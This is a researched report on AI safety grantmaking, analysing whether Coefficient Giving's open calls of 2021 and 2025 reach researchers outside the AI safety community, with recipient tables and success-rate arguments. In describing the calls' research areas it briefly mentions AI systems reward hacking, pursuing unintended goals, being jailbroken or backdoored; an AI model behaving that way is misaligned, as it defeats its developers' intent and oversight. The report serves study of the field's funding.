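# Open requests for proposals as a route for outsiders into AI safety funding

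## How AI safety grants are usually found, and what an open call changes

AI safety is the work of keeping advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, including global catastrophe. Universities, small non-profits and independent researchers do a good deal of it, and many of them depend on philanthropy. By far the largest philanthropic funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Its staff find most of the people they fund through their own research and contacts, but they occasionally issue open calls. An open call is any public invitation to apply for money, so applicants don't need to know the funder. Some open calls are requests for proposals (RFPs), in which a funder describes the work it wants and invites projects. Others are fellowships or government solicitations.

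### The funder and its weight in the field

Coefficient Giving grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017), but its funding took longer to diversify. For most of its history it worked "primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures" (Coefficient Giving, *The Story Behind Our New Name*, 2025). By the time it announced its new name, it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away over $4 billion, across causes from malaria vaccines to farm animals (Coefficient Giving, 2025). It changed its name partly to attract other donors, who supplied over $200 million of the $1 billion or more it directed in 2025 (Coefficient Giving, *2025 Letter from the CEO*, 2026), leaving roughly four fifths to Good Ventures.

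Applicants have to convince Coefficient Giving's staff, who investigate and decide. The staff then send a formal recommendation to Good Ventures or another paying partner, which runs its own legal checks. Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* says that over 99.5% of the grants that staff conditionally approve are paid.

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest from a small platform for public grant proposals, is the most useful public source on the funder's size relative to others. The figures below come from its 1 November 2026 edition, and several are best guesses.

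| Funder | Given in 2025 | Grants in 2025 | How to apply, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | 232 | Specific open calls; one team takes general applications |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | not given | Occasional calls, none open |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | 88 | General applications |
| Macroscopic | $30M | not given | By email, mostly without reply |
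| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15M | not given | No application route |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | 27 | Occasional calls, none open |
| Manifund | $6M | 144 | Public proposal at any time |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $1.2M | 20 | Closed; its successor takes general applications |

On these numbers, Coefficient Giving supplied about 72% of the total. This share is approximate because funders give to one another, so some dollars are counted twice, and because the $409 million combines two of Coefficient Giving's public lists, one for AI and one for global catastrophic risks more broadly. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving gives its own 2025 figure as $351 million for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (training and recruiting people). Using that figure in the table instead lowers the share only to 69%.

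Three funders in the table accept general applications: the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Manifund and the Long-Term Future Fund (now through its successor). Together they gave about $42 million, or 7% of the total. The other 93% came from funders that outsiders can mostly approach only through a specific call, or not at all.

### Passive and active grantmaking

In 2024, Open Philanthropy said on its application page that it expected to find most opportunities "via proactive searching and networking", that it would fund very few unsolicited proposals, and that it had no formal process for accepting them. Now called Coefficient Giving, it still describes a typical grant as beginning with a staff investigator, who spots a promising person or organisation, arranges a conversation, and writes up the case for senior colleagues. If they like it, a fuller investigation follows, which usually takes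 one to three months and about 20 hours of the grantee's time. Staff try not to ask for detailed plans unless the grant has a good chance of going ahead.

Staff at Coefficient Giving distinguish between passive and active grantmaking. Passive grantmaking means investigating the new applications and renewals that come in. Active grantmaking means deciding which project or organisation ought to exist, headhunting someone to run it, and persuading that person to take the money. Active grantmaking takes far more staff time, and Coefficient Giving shifted further towards it in 2026, when its AI budget for the year was on track to exceed $1 billion.

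The terms "passive" and "active" leave out a common case, in which an investigator hears good things about an existing lab and gets in touch. The lab hasn't applied, and nobody has headhunted a founder. The funder describes its ordinary grant in much this way. An open call is on the passive side, since staff wait for applications. But an RFP is also partly active, because the funder has already decided what work it wants and leaves open only who will do it.

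### The charge of the small network

A funder that finds grantees through its contacts will tend to fund people its contacts know. In this field many of those contacts belong to the AI safety community, the network of organisations, forums and training programmes that worked on catastrophic AI risk before it was a common academic subject. Much of that network has roots in effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good with limited resources, and in the neighbouring rationalist movement. The charge is that money circulates within this network while able researchers outside it are never mentioned. Brooks, Samworth and colleagues (2026) write in *We're building grantmaking.ai* that most funding opportunities sit "behind insider networks", and that the established funders are best suited to large grants, repeat grantees and projects they already know of. They had an interest in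 saying so, since they were launching an open platform of their own, and they complain about hidden opportunities mainly on behalf of new donors who cannot find projects. But the worry has other support. An earlier edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* notes that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big funders have all been in the field a long time, so their contacts probably overlap. An open call looks like the natural remedy because applicants can approach the funder without an introduction. At Coefficient Giving, a proposal that arrives through an open application may skip the early stage in which an investigator has to notice someone and interest senior staff.

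Open Philanthropy never stated equal access as its aim, though. It described high-risk philanthropy as a "hits business", in which a few enormous successes make up for many failures, and said it would back work more than 90% likely to fail if the expected value was high enough. On that view, a narrow search does little damage as long as the best few projects get funded. But it also gives the funder a reason to worry about a narrow search, since the next enormous success may come from someone unknown to its network.

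### Six steps from the call to a career

An open call helps outsiders at the start by removing the need for an introduction, but they still have six steps to get through and can drop out at any of them.

1. Hearing of the call. News travels through the funder's newsletter and the community's forums, and sometimes a good deal further. CSDE's *New Coefficient Giving Funding for Programs and Events on Global Catastrophic Risk* (2026) carried one call to the readers of a demography centre at the University of Washington.
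2. Believing one is eligible. A statistician who reads the words "global catastrophic risk" may well conclude that the funder wants somebody else. So may anyone who remembers the old advice about unsolicited proposals.
3. Writing something the reader accepts. In Project Tailwind, a 2026 call for founders of new AI safety organisations, Coefficient Giving automatically filters out submissions that are unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI or that look AI-generated, Manifund reports. Someone who describes relevant work in the vocabulary of another field could fall at that filter before a human being has read a line.
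4. Being judged. A typical grant at Coefficient Giving now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the investigator. That makes for quick decisions, and it also means that a great deal hangs on what two people find convincing. A science agency would more often use a peer review panel, a group of outside researchers who rank the proposals.
5. Being able to take the money. Universities have their own rules on contracts, hiring and indirect costs (the share of a grant they keep for buildings and administration). They are also slower to pay. In the funder's figures for 2024 the median wait between approval and payment was 50 days for an American university and 76 for a foreign one, against 22 for other American non-profits.
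6. Staying in the field. Grants run out. A researcher who writes one paper on the funder's problem and then goes back to her old subject has done the work, but the field is no larger than before.

An open call mainly changes who hears about the funding and who thinks it is meant for them. A detailed RFP can also help outsiders write their applications, because it can include information that insiders would learn in conversation. An open call has much less effect on who reads the applications, whether a university will sign the contract, or what happens when the grant ends. It can therefore still fund much the same people as before, and the total number of applications will not show at what stage other people dropped out or were rejected.

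### Three ways of being an outsider

Whether open calls bring in outsiders depends a good deal on who counts as an outsider. An applicant can be one in any of three senses. They may not work for an organisation in the AI safety community, they may have no earlier grants from its funders or affiliations with its groups, or they may not have worked on the funder's problem before.

Most of the confusion about who counts as an outsider involves university staff. Professors at the Center for Human-Compatible AI are outsiders if classified by employer, because the centre belongs to the University of California, Berkeley, but they have close ties to the field. In 2026, according to Manifund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund invited the centre onto a panel of nine trusted organisations that comment on other people's proposed grants. An analyst who counted all awards to universities as awards to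 outsiders would include some of the people who have worked in the field longest.

The same goes for students. The research training programme MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) started as a side project of some students affiliated with the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, and Coefficient Giving says it made its first grant to them, of $250,000, in 2019. The students didn't work for a community organisation, but they were affiliated with a group devoted to the risks the funder cared about.

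A researcher can also be an outsider by employer and ties but not by subject. For example, a computer scientist may have spent ten years studying what goes on inside neural networks without ever meeting anyone from the AI safety community. Her subject, called interpretability, is one that AI safety funders pay for, so she mostly needs to learn that the money exists. A mathematician with no background in AI has a harder problem, because he would have to find a question before he could write a proposal.

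Such outsiders sometimes get money without an open call. In 2026, Coefficient Giving approved $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. It approved the grant 12 days after the first conversation. Tsimerman seems to be an outsider, judging by his field, though he may have had ties to the community that the announcement doesn't mention. The usual method can therefore reach people outside the community, at least if they are famous enough to be found. But we can't infer much from this case about the prospects of an assistant professor unknown to the staff.

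### Why a list of winners cannot show bias

Suppose a call draws 400 applicants, of whom 300 are outsiders, judged by their ties. The funder makes 24 awards and gives 12 of them to outsiders. It could then truthfully say in a press release that half the winners are outsiders.

| Invented example | Applicants | Awards | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders | 300 | 12 | 4% |
| Insiders | 100 | 12 | 12% |
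| All | 400 | 24 | 6% |

If 300 outsiders and 100 insiders apply to a call and 12 from each group win grants, 4% of outsiders and 12% of insiders succeed. If 100 outsiders and 300 insiders had applied and the same 24 people had won, those rates would be reversed. The published list of winners would be identical in both cases, so nobody can tell whether a call favours insiders or newcomers without knowing how many people from each group applied.

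The test used to decide who is an outsider can also change the result. If 8 of the 12 insider winners were professors, counting by employer would classify them as outsiders, and outsiders would then hold 20 of the 24 awards even though the winners were the same.

Even the success rates would not settle the matter. Insiders may have written better proposals, or they may have asked a friend at the funder which ideas were worth submitting and dropped the weak ones. A gap between 4% and 12% is a reason to look at how reviewers scored comparable proposals, but it doesn't prove that they scored them unfairly. The rates also leave out everyone who never applied. If a call reached only 30 outsiders and funded 4 of them, their success rate would be 13%, even if thousands of others never saw the call.

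Funders mostly publish only the grants they make, and they sometimes leave some out. Coefficient Giving lists grants on its funds' pages, but Manifund notes that several large awards from 2026 are missing, including $160 million for a new research organisation called Resolution. The public list for the whole AI fund shows 189 grants in 2025, but in its CEO letter the funder reports more than 200 for technical AI safety alone. It doesn't give the number of applicants alongside that figure.

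Some smaller funders do report how many applications they received. The public grantmaking.ai round that Brooks and colleagues ran in 2026 funded 33 of 581 applications, just under 6%. A fund for corrigibility research (work on AI systems that accept correction) funded 8 of more than 100 applicants in its first round. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, chose the projects in its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* from over 100 proposals. The announcement names the recipients, including Morgan State University and the University of Toronto, so a reader can apply the employer test, but only to the winners. None of these totals separates insiders from outsiders. For the grantmaking.ai round, readers could sort all 581 applications by hand, because Brooks and colleagues promised to publish every one, including those rejected.

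## The 2021 call for alignment projects

In October 2021 Open Philanthropy invited researchers to propose projects on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems that are more capable than their designers but still try to do what the designers wanted. The projects had to work with deep learning systems, meaning large neural networks. Open Philanthropy dates the awards to April 2022, and the published total is now $16.6 million. Nearly all the named recipients were at universities.

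Alexander Berger, then the funder's co-chief executive, recalls in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* that the staff wanted open calls to turn up strong opportunities they wouldn't have found otherwise. It is therefore fair to ask how many of this call's winners the staff already knew.

### Terms of the call

Anyone could apply, whether they worked at a university, in industry or alone. Open Philanthropy published the terms on its website, as *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment*, and on two of the community's forums, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Asya Bergal, who wrote the call's account of AI risk with Nick Beckstead, posted the LessWrong copy, *Open Philanthropy 2021 AI Alignment RFP* (2021), on 28 October under the username abergal. Researchers without ties to the community were less likely to read either forum, and the public record doesn't show how the winners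 heard of the call.

Applicants sent a CV, an estimated budget and duration, and a project description of 2 to 5 pages, excluding references. The description had to cover the planned steps and the hoped-for result, and explain how that result would reduce the risks that worried the funder. Everyone had to write the full description at the outset, including applicants whom staff would reject at first reading, whereas in 2025 the funder asked for 300 words first.

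Staff then reviewed the proposals in two stages. Applicants who passed the first stage could expect follow-up questions or an interview, and Open Philanthropy hoped to decide by late March, about ten weeks after the deadline.

The funder normally limited grants to $1 million and two years. Applicants who wanted more money had to explain why $1 million wasn't enough, and the funder would consider a longer project if outside rules required one. Each grantee had to submit a three-page progress report every six months and a final report at the end. The funder would not renew grants, though staff might invite grantees who had done outstanding work to apply for larger, longer ones. Two years of funding doesn't usually cover a whole PhD, so a professor who wanted to hire a PhD student would have needed another source of money for the remaining years.

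Open Philanthropy also offered grantees money to fine-tune OpenAI's larger models (train them further on chosen examples), a service OpenAI had just begun to sell in 2021. This offer probably mattered most to academics. The public language models that a university lab could experiment on at the time included GPT-2 and GPT-J-6B, both small compared with companies' own models.

### Four research directions

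Proposals had to fit one of four directions, each with its own document. Bergal and Beckstead worked on all four documents. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, joined them on the first; Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy on the second; and Owain Evans, an alignment researcher, on the fourth.

The first direction was measuring and forecasting risks. Proposals could measure reward hacking, where a system earns a high reward in a way nobody intended, or cases where a trained system keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. They could also look for abilities that appear unexpectedly. The funder was most interested in how such risks change as systems improve.

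The second direction was techniques for enhancing human feedback. Developers often train AI systems by having people rate what the system does, then adjusting the system to get higher ratings. This works poorly when the behaviour is too complicated or too slow for a person to judge. Open Philanthropy wanted general techniques for producing good ratings in these cases, and preferred that applicants test them by training a model on a task that would otherwise be hard.

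The third direction was interpretability. A project could match small groups of neurons to algorithms that a person can follow, look for larger structures that make a network easier to understand, or study neurons that respond to several unrelated things. Attempts to do this in bigger models were particularly welcome.

The fourth direction was truthful and honest AI. A truthful system avoids saying false things, and an honest one accurately reports what it believes, so an honest system can still be wrong. Researchers could propose definitions, benchmarks or training methods, provided the resulting models still did well on standard tests.

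Much of this overlaps with questions that computer scientists already ask for their own reasons. A language researcher whose model invents facts has a truthfulness problem whether or not she believes that AI could escape human control. The awards fit that pattern. On the latest list, 8 of the 24 named recipients fall under truthful and honest AI, 7 under human feedback and 6 under interpretability. Only 2 fall under measuring and forecasting risks, arguably the direction that depends most on sharing the funder's worries. Perhaps few people proposed such work, or the proposals were weak. The remaining recipient, Chelsea Finn of Stanford, is listed under "Other", so the staff were willing to make an exception to their rule about the four directions.

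### Changes from the draft

Open Philanthropy posted a draft of the *Request for proposals* on the Alignment Forum for comment before publishing it. The final version kept most of the text but changed several of the terms.

| Term | Draft | Published call |
|---|---|---|
| Normal maximum | $750,000 | $1 million |
| Deadline | 1 December 2021 | 10 January 2022, then 17 January |
| Project description | Up to 10 pages | 2 to 5 pages, excluding references |
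| Duration | Up to 2 years | Up to 2 years, longer if outside rules require it |

The funder published the call on 28 October and gave applicants 81 days to apply, rather than the 34 they would have had under the earlier December deadline. The extra weeks probably helped outsiders more than insiders, because people on the Alignment Forum had been able to read the draft since August and could have started early.

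The effect of the shorter project description on outsiders is less clear. It saved everyone work, and an academic who wasn't sure that the money was meant for her risked less time by applying. But five pages also give an unknown applicant less room to show that she can do the work, so reviewers have to rely more on her CV.

### The published results

The total and the list of names have both changed. The earliest version, in Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems*, dates from 2022, and Open Philanthropy revised the page in March 2024. Good Ventures' page of the same title gives the May 2025 figures.

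| Version | Total | Names | Changes to the names |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $14,459,002 | 24 | |
| March 2024 | $15,700,072 | 23 | Added: Surya Ganguli, Daniel Kang, David Krueger. Removed: Monte MacDiarmid, James Payor, Gabriel Recchia, Kevin Wang |
| May 2025 | $16,604,737 | 24 | Added: Yonatan Belinkov |

All three versions list April 2022 as the award date, and none includes a reason for the changes. The new names may be people whose universities were slow to sign, or people whom staff funded later and listed under the same heading.

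The removals matter more for the question of outsiders, because the four people removed were the only ones in the 2022 list with no institution beside their names. They made up one in six of the recipients named that year. Someone who read only the current list would conclude that the call funded only staff of established institutions. The four may have asked for privacy or never taken the money. It isn't clear whether the total still includes their grants.

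Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures write that recipients "include" the people listed, so there may be others. In total, 28 names appear across the three versions. If those are all the recipients and all were paid, the average grant was about $590,000. If only the 24 currently listed count, it was about $690,000. Both averages are below even the draft's maximum of $750,000, although some individual grants may have been larger.

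Open Philanthropy seems never to have published the number of applications, so the call's success rates are unknown. It gives no figure in the call, in any version of the list or in Berger's review of the year. This is a little odd, because it reported more than 180 applicants for its PhD fellowship in 2018 and 397 for the 2021 class of the *Open Phil AI Fellowship*. Berger writes that the Regranting Challenge, a $150 million competition for other grantmakers, drew a larger, stronger and broader set of applications than his staff expected, but he makes no such remark about the alignment call.

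### The recipients under the three tests

All 24 people on the May 2025 list are outsiders in the sense that none works at an organisation that belongs to the AI safety community. Twenty-two work at universities. David McAllester is at the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, a small graduate school for computer science, and Peter Clark is at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory.

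The test of ties gives a different answer, since at least three of the 24 had links to the community before the call opened.

Ruth Fong of Princeton was a doctoral student at Oxford in 2018, when Open Philanthropy chose her and six others from the 180-odd applicants for the first class of its *Open Phil AI Fellowship*. She had therefore first come to the funder's notice through an earlier open call.

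In 2016, Open Philanthropy gave $5,555,550 over five years to launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. It named Michael Wellman of the University of Michigan among the principal investigators and collaborators.

David Krueger of the University of Cambridge had the closest ties. Open Philanthropy dates its grant of $250,000 over four years for his research to April 2021. A month later, the Long-Term Future Fund granted up to $200,000 more for students and computing at what it called his "new AI safety lab" (*May 2021*, 2021). He had as much as $450,000 from two of the community's funders before the call came out. He isn't on the 2022 list, so he may have come in later than the rest.

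Several other cases are less certain. Surya Ganguli of Stanford had supervised Stanislav Fort, whom Open Philanthropy made a fellow in 2020, but a supervisor doesn't necessarily know who funds his student. By April 2024, Samuel Bowman, Roger Grosse, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and He He belonged, like Krueger, to the *AI Existential Safety Community*, a network of researchers run by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks. The institute gives no joining dates, so any of the four might have joined because of the grant.

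Whether a researcher had already worked on the funder's problem depends on how broadly that problem is defined. If it includes interpretability, as it does here, Fong and Krueger both had. Fong was studying the internal representations of neural networks in 2018, and the Long-Term Future Fund praised Krueger's earlier safety work when it funded his lab. Wellman probably had too, given his role in the Berkeley centre. Hadfield-Menell probably had as well, since he leads the Algorithmic Alignment Group at MIT and is unlikely to have taken up alignment only in 2022.

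The table applies the tests of ties and subject to each name. A dash means that no earlier link or work is established, though there may have been some.

| Recipient | Institution | Direction | Ties before the call | Earlier work on the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Bau | Northeastern | Interpretability | — | — |
| Eugene Belilovsky | Concordia | Interpretability | — | — |
| Yonatan Belinkov | Technion | Interpretability | — | — |
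| Ruth Fong | Princeton | Interpretability | Yes: 2018 fellow | Yes |
| Surya Ganguli | Stanford | Interpretability | Indirect: student was a fellow | — |
| Roger Grosse | Toronto | Interpretability | Uncertain: undated membership | — |
| David McAllester | Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago | Measuring risks | — | — |
| Michael Wellman | Michigan | Measuring risks | Yes: Berkeley centre, 2016 | Probable |
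| Yoav Artzi | Cornell | Human feedback | — | — |
| Samuel Bowman | New York University | Human feedback | Uncertain: undated membership | — |
| Greg Durrett | Texas at Austin | Human feedback | — | — |
| Faramarz Fekri | Georgia Tech | Human feedback | — | — |
| Mohit Iyyer | Massachusetts, Amherst | Human feedback | — | — |
| Daniel Kang | Illinois | Human feedback | — | — |
| Victor Veitch | Chicago | Human feedback | — | — |
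| David Blei | Columbia | Truthful AI | — | — |
| Peter Clark | Allen Institute for AI | Truthful AI | — | — |
| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | MIT | Truthful AI | Uncertain: undated membership | Probable |
| Tatsunori Hashimoto | Stanford | Truthful AI | — | — |
| He He | New York University | Truthful AI | Uncertain: undated membership | — |
| Dan Klein | Berkeley | Truthful AI | — | — |
| David Krueger | Cambridge | Truthful AI | Yes: two grants in 2021 | Yes |
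| Colin Raffel | North Carolina, Chapel Hill | Truthful AI | — | — |
| Chelsea Finn | Stanford | Other | — | — |

So all 24 are outsiders by employer. At most 21 are outsiders by ties, and at most 22 by subject, or 20 if the two probable cases are right. If Ganguli and the four people with undated memberships all had ties in 2021, the number of outsiders by ties would fall to 16, and checking the other names further could only lower it.

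Of these upper limits, the one for grantees who were new to their subject is probably the furthest from the true number. Applicants had to submit a CV and a plan that they could finish in two years, which left little time to learn a new field. Someone who won a grant for interpretability had most likely done some interpretability already. The call was better suited to researchers whose existing work was useful for alignment than to people who would have had to change fields.

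Berger hoped to find people whom the staff would otherwise have missed. Open Philanthropy had already funded Fong and Krueger, and had named Wellman in an earlier grant. It had less obvious reason to know most of the others, which is mildly encouraging, but many of them were established professors at well-known universities, and a determined search of the usual kind might have found them too.

### Recipients' later work

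David Bau is the clearest example of a recipient who stayed. Open Philanthropy gave Northeastern another $562,128 over two years for his research on interpreting large language models, apparently in November 2022, seven months after the first award. At most one of his six-monthly reports would have been due by then. Open Philanthropy then gave $116,072 for a postdoctoral researcher, Sam Marks, to work on interpretability in Bau's lab. In 2024 it added $1,095,017 over two years, enough to carry the work into 2026. The three later grants total $1.77 million, well above the original call's usual limit for one project. The ban on renewals evidently didn't stop a successful grantee from getting more money.

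Bau has no established tie to the funder before April 2022 and has had a strong one since. Anyone who classified him from today's grant records would call him an insider, but the open call may have made him one. Whether the call changed his research is less clear, because he might have pursued it with other funding. The funding for Marks's post is better evidence of growth, because it paid for an additional researcher.

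Bowman also did more alignment work afterwards. According to Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* entry, which copies the funder's grants database, Open Philanthropy recommended $40,000 over three years in June 2022 for a project he led on data and methods for aligning language models. The money went through the initiative, a non-profit that supports university researchers.

Hadfield-Menell's group at MIT has trained others in the field, including his doctoral student Stephen Casper, who works on AI safety and interpretability and has also worked at the UK's AI Security Institute. Krueger also stayed in the field, and Open Philanthropy gave Usman Anwar £5,000 for machine learning research with him. But Krueger was running a safety lab before the call, and Hadfield-Menell was probably already working on alignment, so neither case shows that the call brought someone new into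 the field.

Three more recipients showed signs of interest in AI safety, though not of research on it. Grosse and He are members of the Future of Life Institute's network. Veitch signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI, published in May 2023, as did Bowman and Hadfield-Menell. Signing a statement or joining a network takes little time, so these are better evidence of what the professors thought than of how they spent their time.

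Seven of the 24 therefore had some visible connection to safety after the award, and five of them (Bau, Bowman, Grosse, He and Veitch) might have been new to the field. The real number could well be higher, because later grants from the same funder are easy to trace, but a professor who kept working on truthful language models with government money and never joined a network or signed a letter would not appear in any of these records.

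## The 2025 call for technical AI safety research

In early 2025 Open Philanthropy issued a call for technical AI safety research. It expected to spend about $40 million over five months, more than twice the published total for the 2021 call, and had more money available if enough good applications came in. Its technical AI safety team had made $40 million in grants in the whole of 2024, according to a later job advertisement, Coefficient Giving's *Senior Program Associate/Associate Program Officer/Senior Program Officer, Technical AI Safety* (2025). Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) encouraged people to apply whether they were experts on the topics or had "barely thought about them".

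They also described the RFP as "partly an experiment to inform us about the demand for funding". That gave them a second reason to make applying easy, since a long form would have put off some of the people whose demand they wanted to measure.

### A shorter first application

Applicants started with a 300-word expression of interest (EOI). Staff read EOIs as they arrived and expected to answer each within two weeks. If they liked the idea, they asked for a full proposal with research plans, a timeline, a budget and details of the organisation. The proposal and a short video call would probably be enough for a small grant, but larger grants needed more discussion.

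| Term | 2021 call | 2025 call |
|---|---|---|
| First application | 2 to 5 pages, CV and estimated budget | 300-word EOI |
| Timing | Decision about ten weeks after the deadline | Reply to the EOI within two weeks, decision about two months after the full proposal |
| Usual size | Up to $1 million | $50,000 to $5 million |
| What the money could pay for | Research projects | Five kinds of grant |
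| Link to the funder's worries about AI | Required in the first application | Staff might ask for it later |
| Topics | 4 directions | 21 areas |

Applicants whom the staff rejected at the first stage had lost perhaps a morning's work, and they heard within two weeks if the staff kept to their timetable. Successful applicants probably saved no time, because they still had to write the full proposal. But applicants the staff didn't know had even less space in the first application than in 2021 to show that they could do the work.

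Several other terms made it easier to apply. Applicants could submit any number of EOIs, so a researcher with three ideas didn't have to guess which one the staff would prefer. Graduate students could submit their own applications, for example to buy computing power for a more ambitious project. People could also apply without being sure they would take the money. The staff's example was someone who asks for funding to start a university lab but might go into industry instead.

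Staff could also answer an EOI with "revise and resubmit". This probably mattered more to outsiders than to insiders, who could sometimes ask staff about their ideas before applying. There are no public figures on how many applicants received this answer or how many of them later won a grant.

The five kinds of grant were:

- research expenses, such as computing time and fees for using companies' models, with faster decisions for some of them
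- single projects, usually lasting six months to two years, including salaries
- start-up packages for new academic labs, open to new faculty and to people still looking for a faculty job
- general support for existing research organisations outside universities
- money to start a new research organisation outside universities, or a new team at an existing organisation, with a higher bar than for other grants.

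Of these, the start-up packages were probably the best way to bring people into the field permanently. A professor setting up a lab has few students and may not have settled on a line of research, so early funding can influence what the lab does for years. An established professor with a two-year project grant can more easily treat the project as a sideline. Universities had to limit indirect costs to 10% of direct costs.

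Insiders could apply for both kinds of grant for organisations outside universities. An established group in the AI safety community could apply for general support, for example, so Open Philanthropy hadn't reserved the $40 million for newcomers under any of the three tests. Most of the money may still have gone to researchers at universities or working alone. When Coefficient Giving described its technical grants later in 2025, it gave the RFP as its example of project funding for academics and independent researchers. Its examples of general support were FAR.AI and Redwood Research, two non-profits in the field, and it didn't connect them with the call.

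### Stars, daggers and a reading order

The staff divided the 21 research areas into five clusters. They starred their favourite areas and put a dagger on those where they would set a high bar.

| Cluster | Starred | Unmarked | Dagger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial machine learning | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Exploring sophisticated misbehavior in LLMs (large language models) | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Model transparency | 1 | 5 | 1 |
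| Trust from first principles | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Alternative approaches to mitigating AI risks | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 8 | 10 | 3 |

The staff advised anyone considering more than one area to avoid those marked with a dagger and, ideally, choose one marked with a star. Applicants had to read the RFP itself to see all the marks, because Open Philanthropy's announcement on LessWrong showed only six of the eight stars and none of the daggers.

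The call starred its favoured topics, which suited some outsiders better than others. Half of the starred topics were in adversarial machine learning, where researchers attack AI systems to find their weaknesses. Computer security researchers already do similar work, so they could find a starred topic close to their own.

People from more distant subjects had a harder time. The three dagger areas, where the bar was higher, were new kinds of language model that are easier to understand, conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI, and entirely new approaches to aligning systems far more capable than people. A philosopher would most naturally have applied under the second, and a mathematician with an original idea under the third. A theorist had one unmarked option, the study of why models generalise as they do. The staff would also fund some work outside the 21 areas, but they gave priority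 to work within them and admitted that the list leaned towards subjects their evaluators knew.

A separate guide, Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), explained each area's purpose and eligibility criteria and described what else the staff would like to see. On the Alignment Forum, Open Philanthropy offered the guide as a resource for technical people new to alignment, with about a hundred example projects and links to hundreds of papers and posts. A researcher with the right skills but no research question of her own could adapt one of the examples.

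Some of the eligibility criteria ruled out projects that an academic might have proposed. For jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to break its developer's rules), applicants had to study models that competently pursue a forbidden goal. A project on models that merely hallucinate or misunderstand a request didn't qualify. For backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave), applicants had to assume an attacker with complete access to the model's internal settings. The staff gave low priority to studies of weaker attackers, such as one who can only tamper with the human ratings used in training, and might exclude them. A security researcher could reasonably find the weaker attacker more realistic, but she could learn from the guide that the staff disagreed before she wrote anything.

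The RFP was long, and its authors advised against reading all of it in detail. They gave newcomers and specialists different places to start:

- Researchers with settled interests could begin with the list of areas, follow the links to the ones they liked, and start drafting.
- People new to AI safety, or open to several areas, were to read the funder's motivations first and only then turn to the list.

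The section on motivations described two situations that worried the staff. In the first, AI systems about as capable as people do much of the world's office work, and some have acquired goals that nobody gave them. In the second, AI systems are far more capable than people, and the safety methods that worked on earlier systems no longer work. A newcomer who followed the advice read the argument for catastrophic risk before any of the research topics. A specialist could submit an EOI without reading it, but the staff warned that they might later ask her to connect her proposal to it.

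### How the call travelled

The staff announced the call on LessWrong, and Open Philanthropy posted the same text on the Effective Altruism Forum. On 10 March, 36 days before the deadline, N. Narayanan also forwarded the call to a computer science mailing list at Auburn University in Alabama. The email (Narayanan, 2025) consisted of a link and three paragraphs of the RFP, including the invitation to people who had barely thought about the topics and the promise that the first step was only 300 words. These passages were probably the most likely to persuade outsiders that they could apply.

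The email shows that a professor could pass the invitation to a whole department in a minute or two. One email is too little evidence to judge how widely the call spread, and there is no public sign that anyone at Auburn applied.

People who heard late about Open Philanthropy's RFP, *A Call for AI Safety Research*, were at a disadvantage, which grew as the staff changed the dates. An early version gave a single deadline of 15 April 2025. The staff later kept the EOI form open until 15 July for applicants they had asked to revise and resubmit. Anyone else could also use it during those three months, but Open Philanthropy warned that they would face a high bar and a slower reply.

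The staff also dropped their July deadline for full proposals and agreed to consider them into August and September, but said the bar would rise as they moved to other projects. An EOI sent in March therefore had a better chance than an identical one sent in May. Forum readers probably heard before most academics did, so the rising bar may have hurt outsiders more than insiders, even though the extra months helped people who had already applied.

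### The awards that can be traced

Open Philanthropy doesn't appear to have published how many EOIs it received, how many full proposals it invited, how many grants it made or how much it spent. Its grant entries, its staff's posts about the call and its later job advertisement don't include these figures, so it is unclear whether spending reached the planned $40 million.

The technical team's total spending doesn't show how much went to the call, because it includes the team's ordinary grants to organisations. The team expected to give more than $130 million in 2025, and MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, an advertisement for fellowships with the team, puts the year's grants at over $150 million. If the call cost what the staff had planned, it accounted for about a quarter of the total.

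The funder listed the recipients of the 2021 call on one page with a total, but it seems to have listed the 2025 grants separately, so readers have to find them one by one. The table shows eight grants to seven researchers or teams. Three have a documented connection to the call, and the other five are possible cases, judging by their subject or date. A dash means that nothing is established either way.

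| Lead researcher | Institution | Amount | Connection to the call | Earlier ties | Earlier work on the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sijia Liu | Michigan State | $484,000 | Stated by the funder | — | — |
| Huan Sun (two grants) | Ohio State | — | Stated second-hand | Uncertain: another safety funder | Yes |
| Anudeep Das | Waterloo | $58,100 | Possible: starred topic | — | — |
| Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi | Waterloo and Carleton | $412,500 | Possible: date | — | — |
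| Furong Huang | Maryland | $1 million | Possible: topic | — | — |
| Kaiqing Zhang | Maryland | — | Possible: topic and date | — | — |
| Emma Pierson | Berkeley | $499,597 | Possible: topic and date | — | — |

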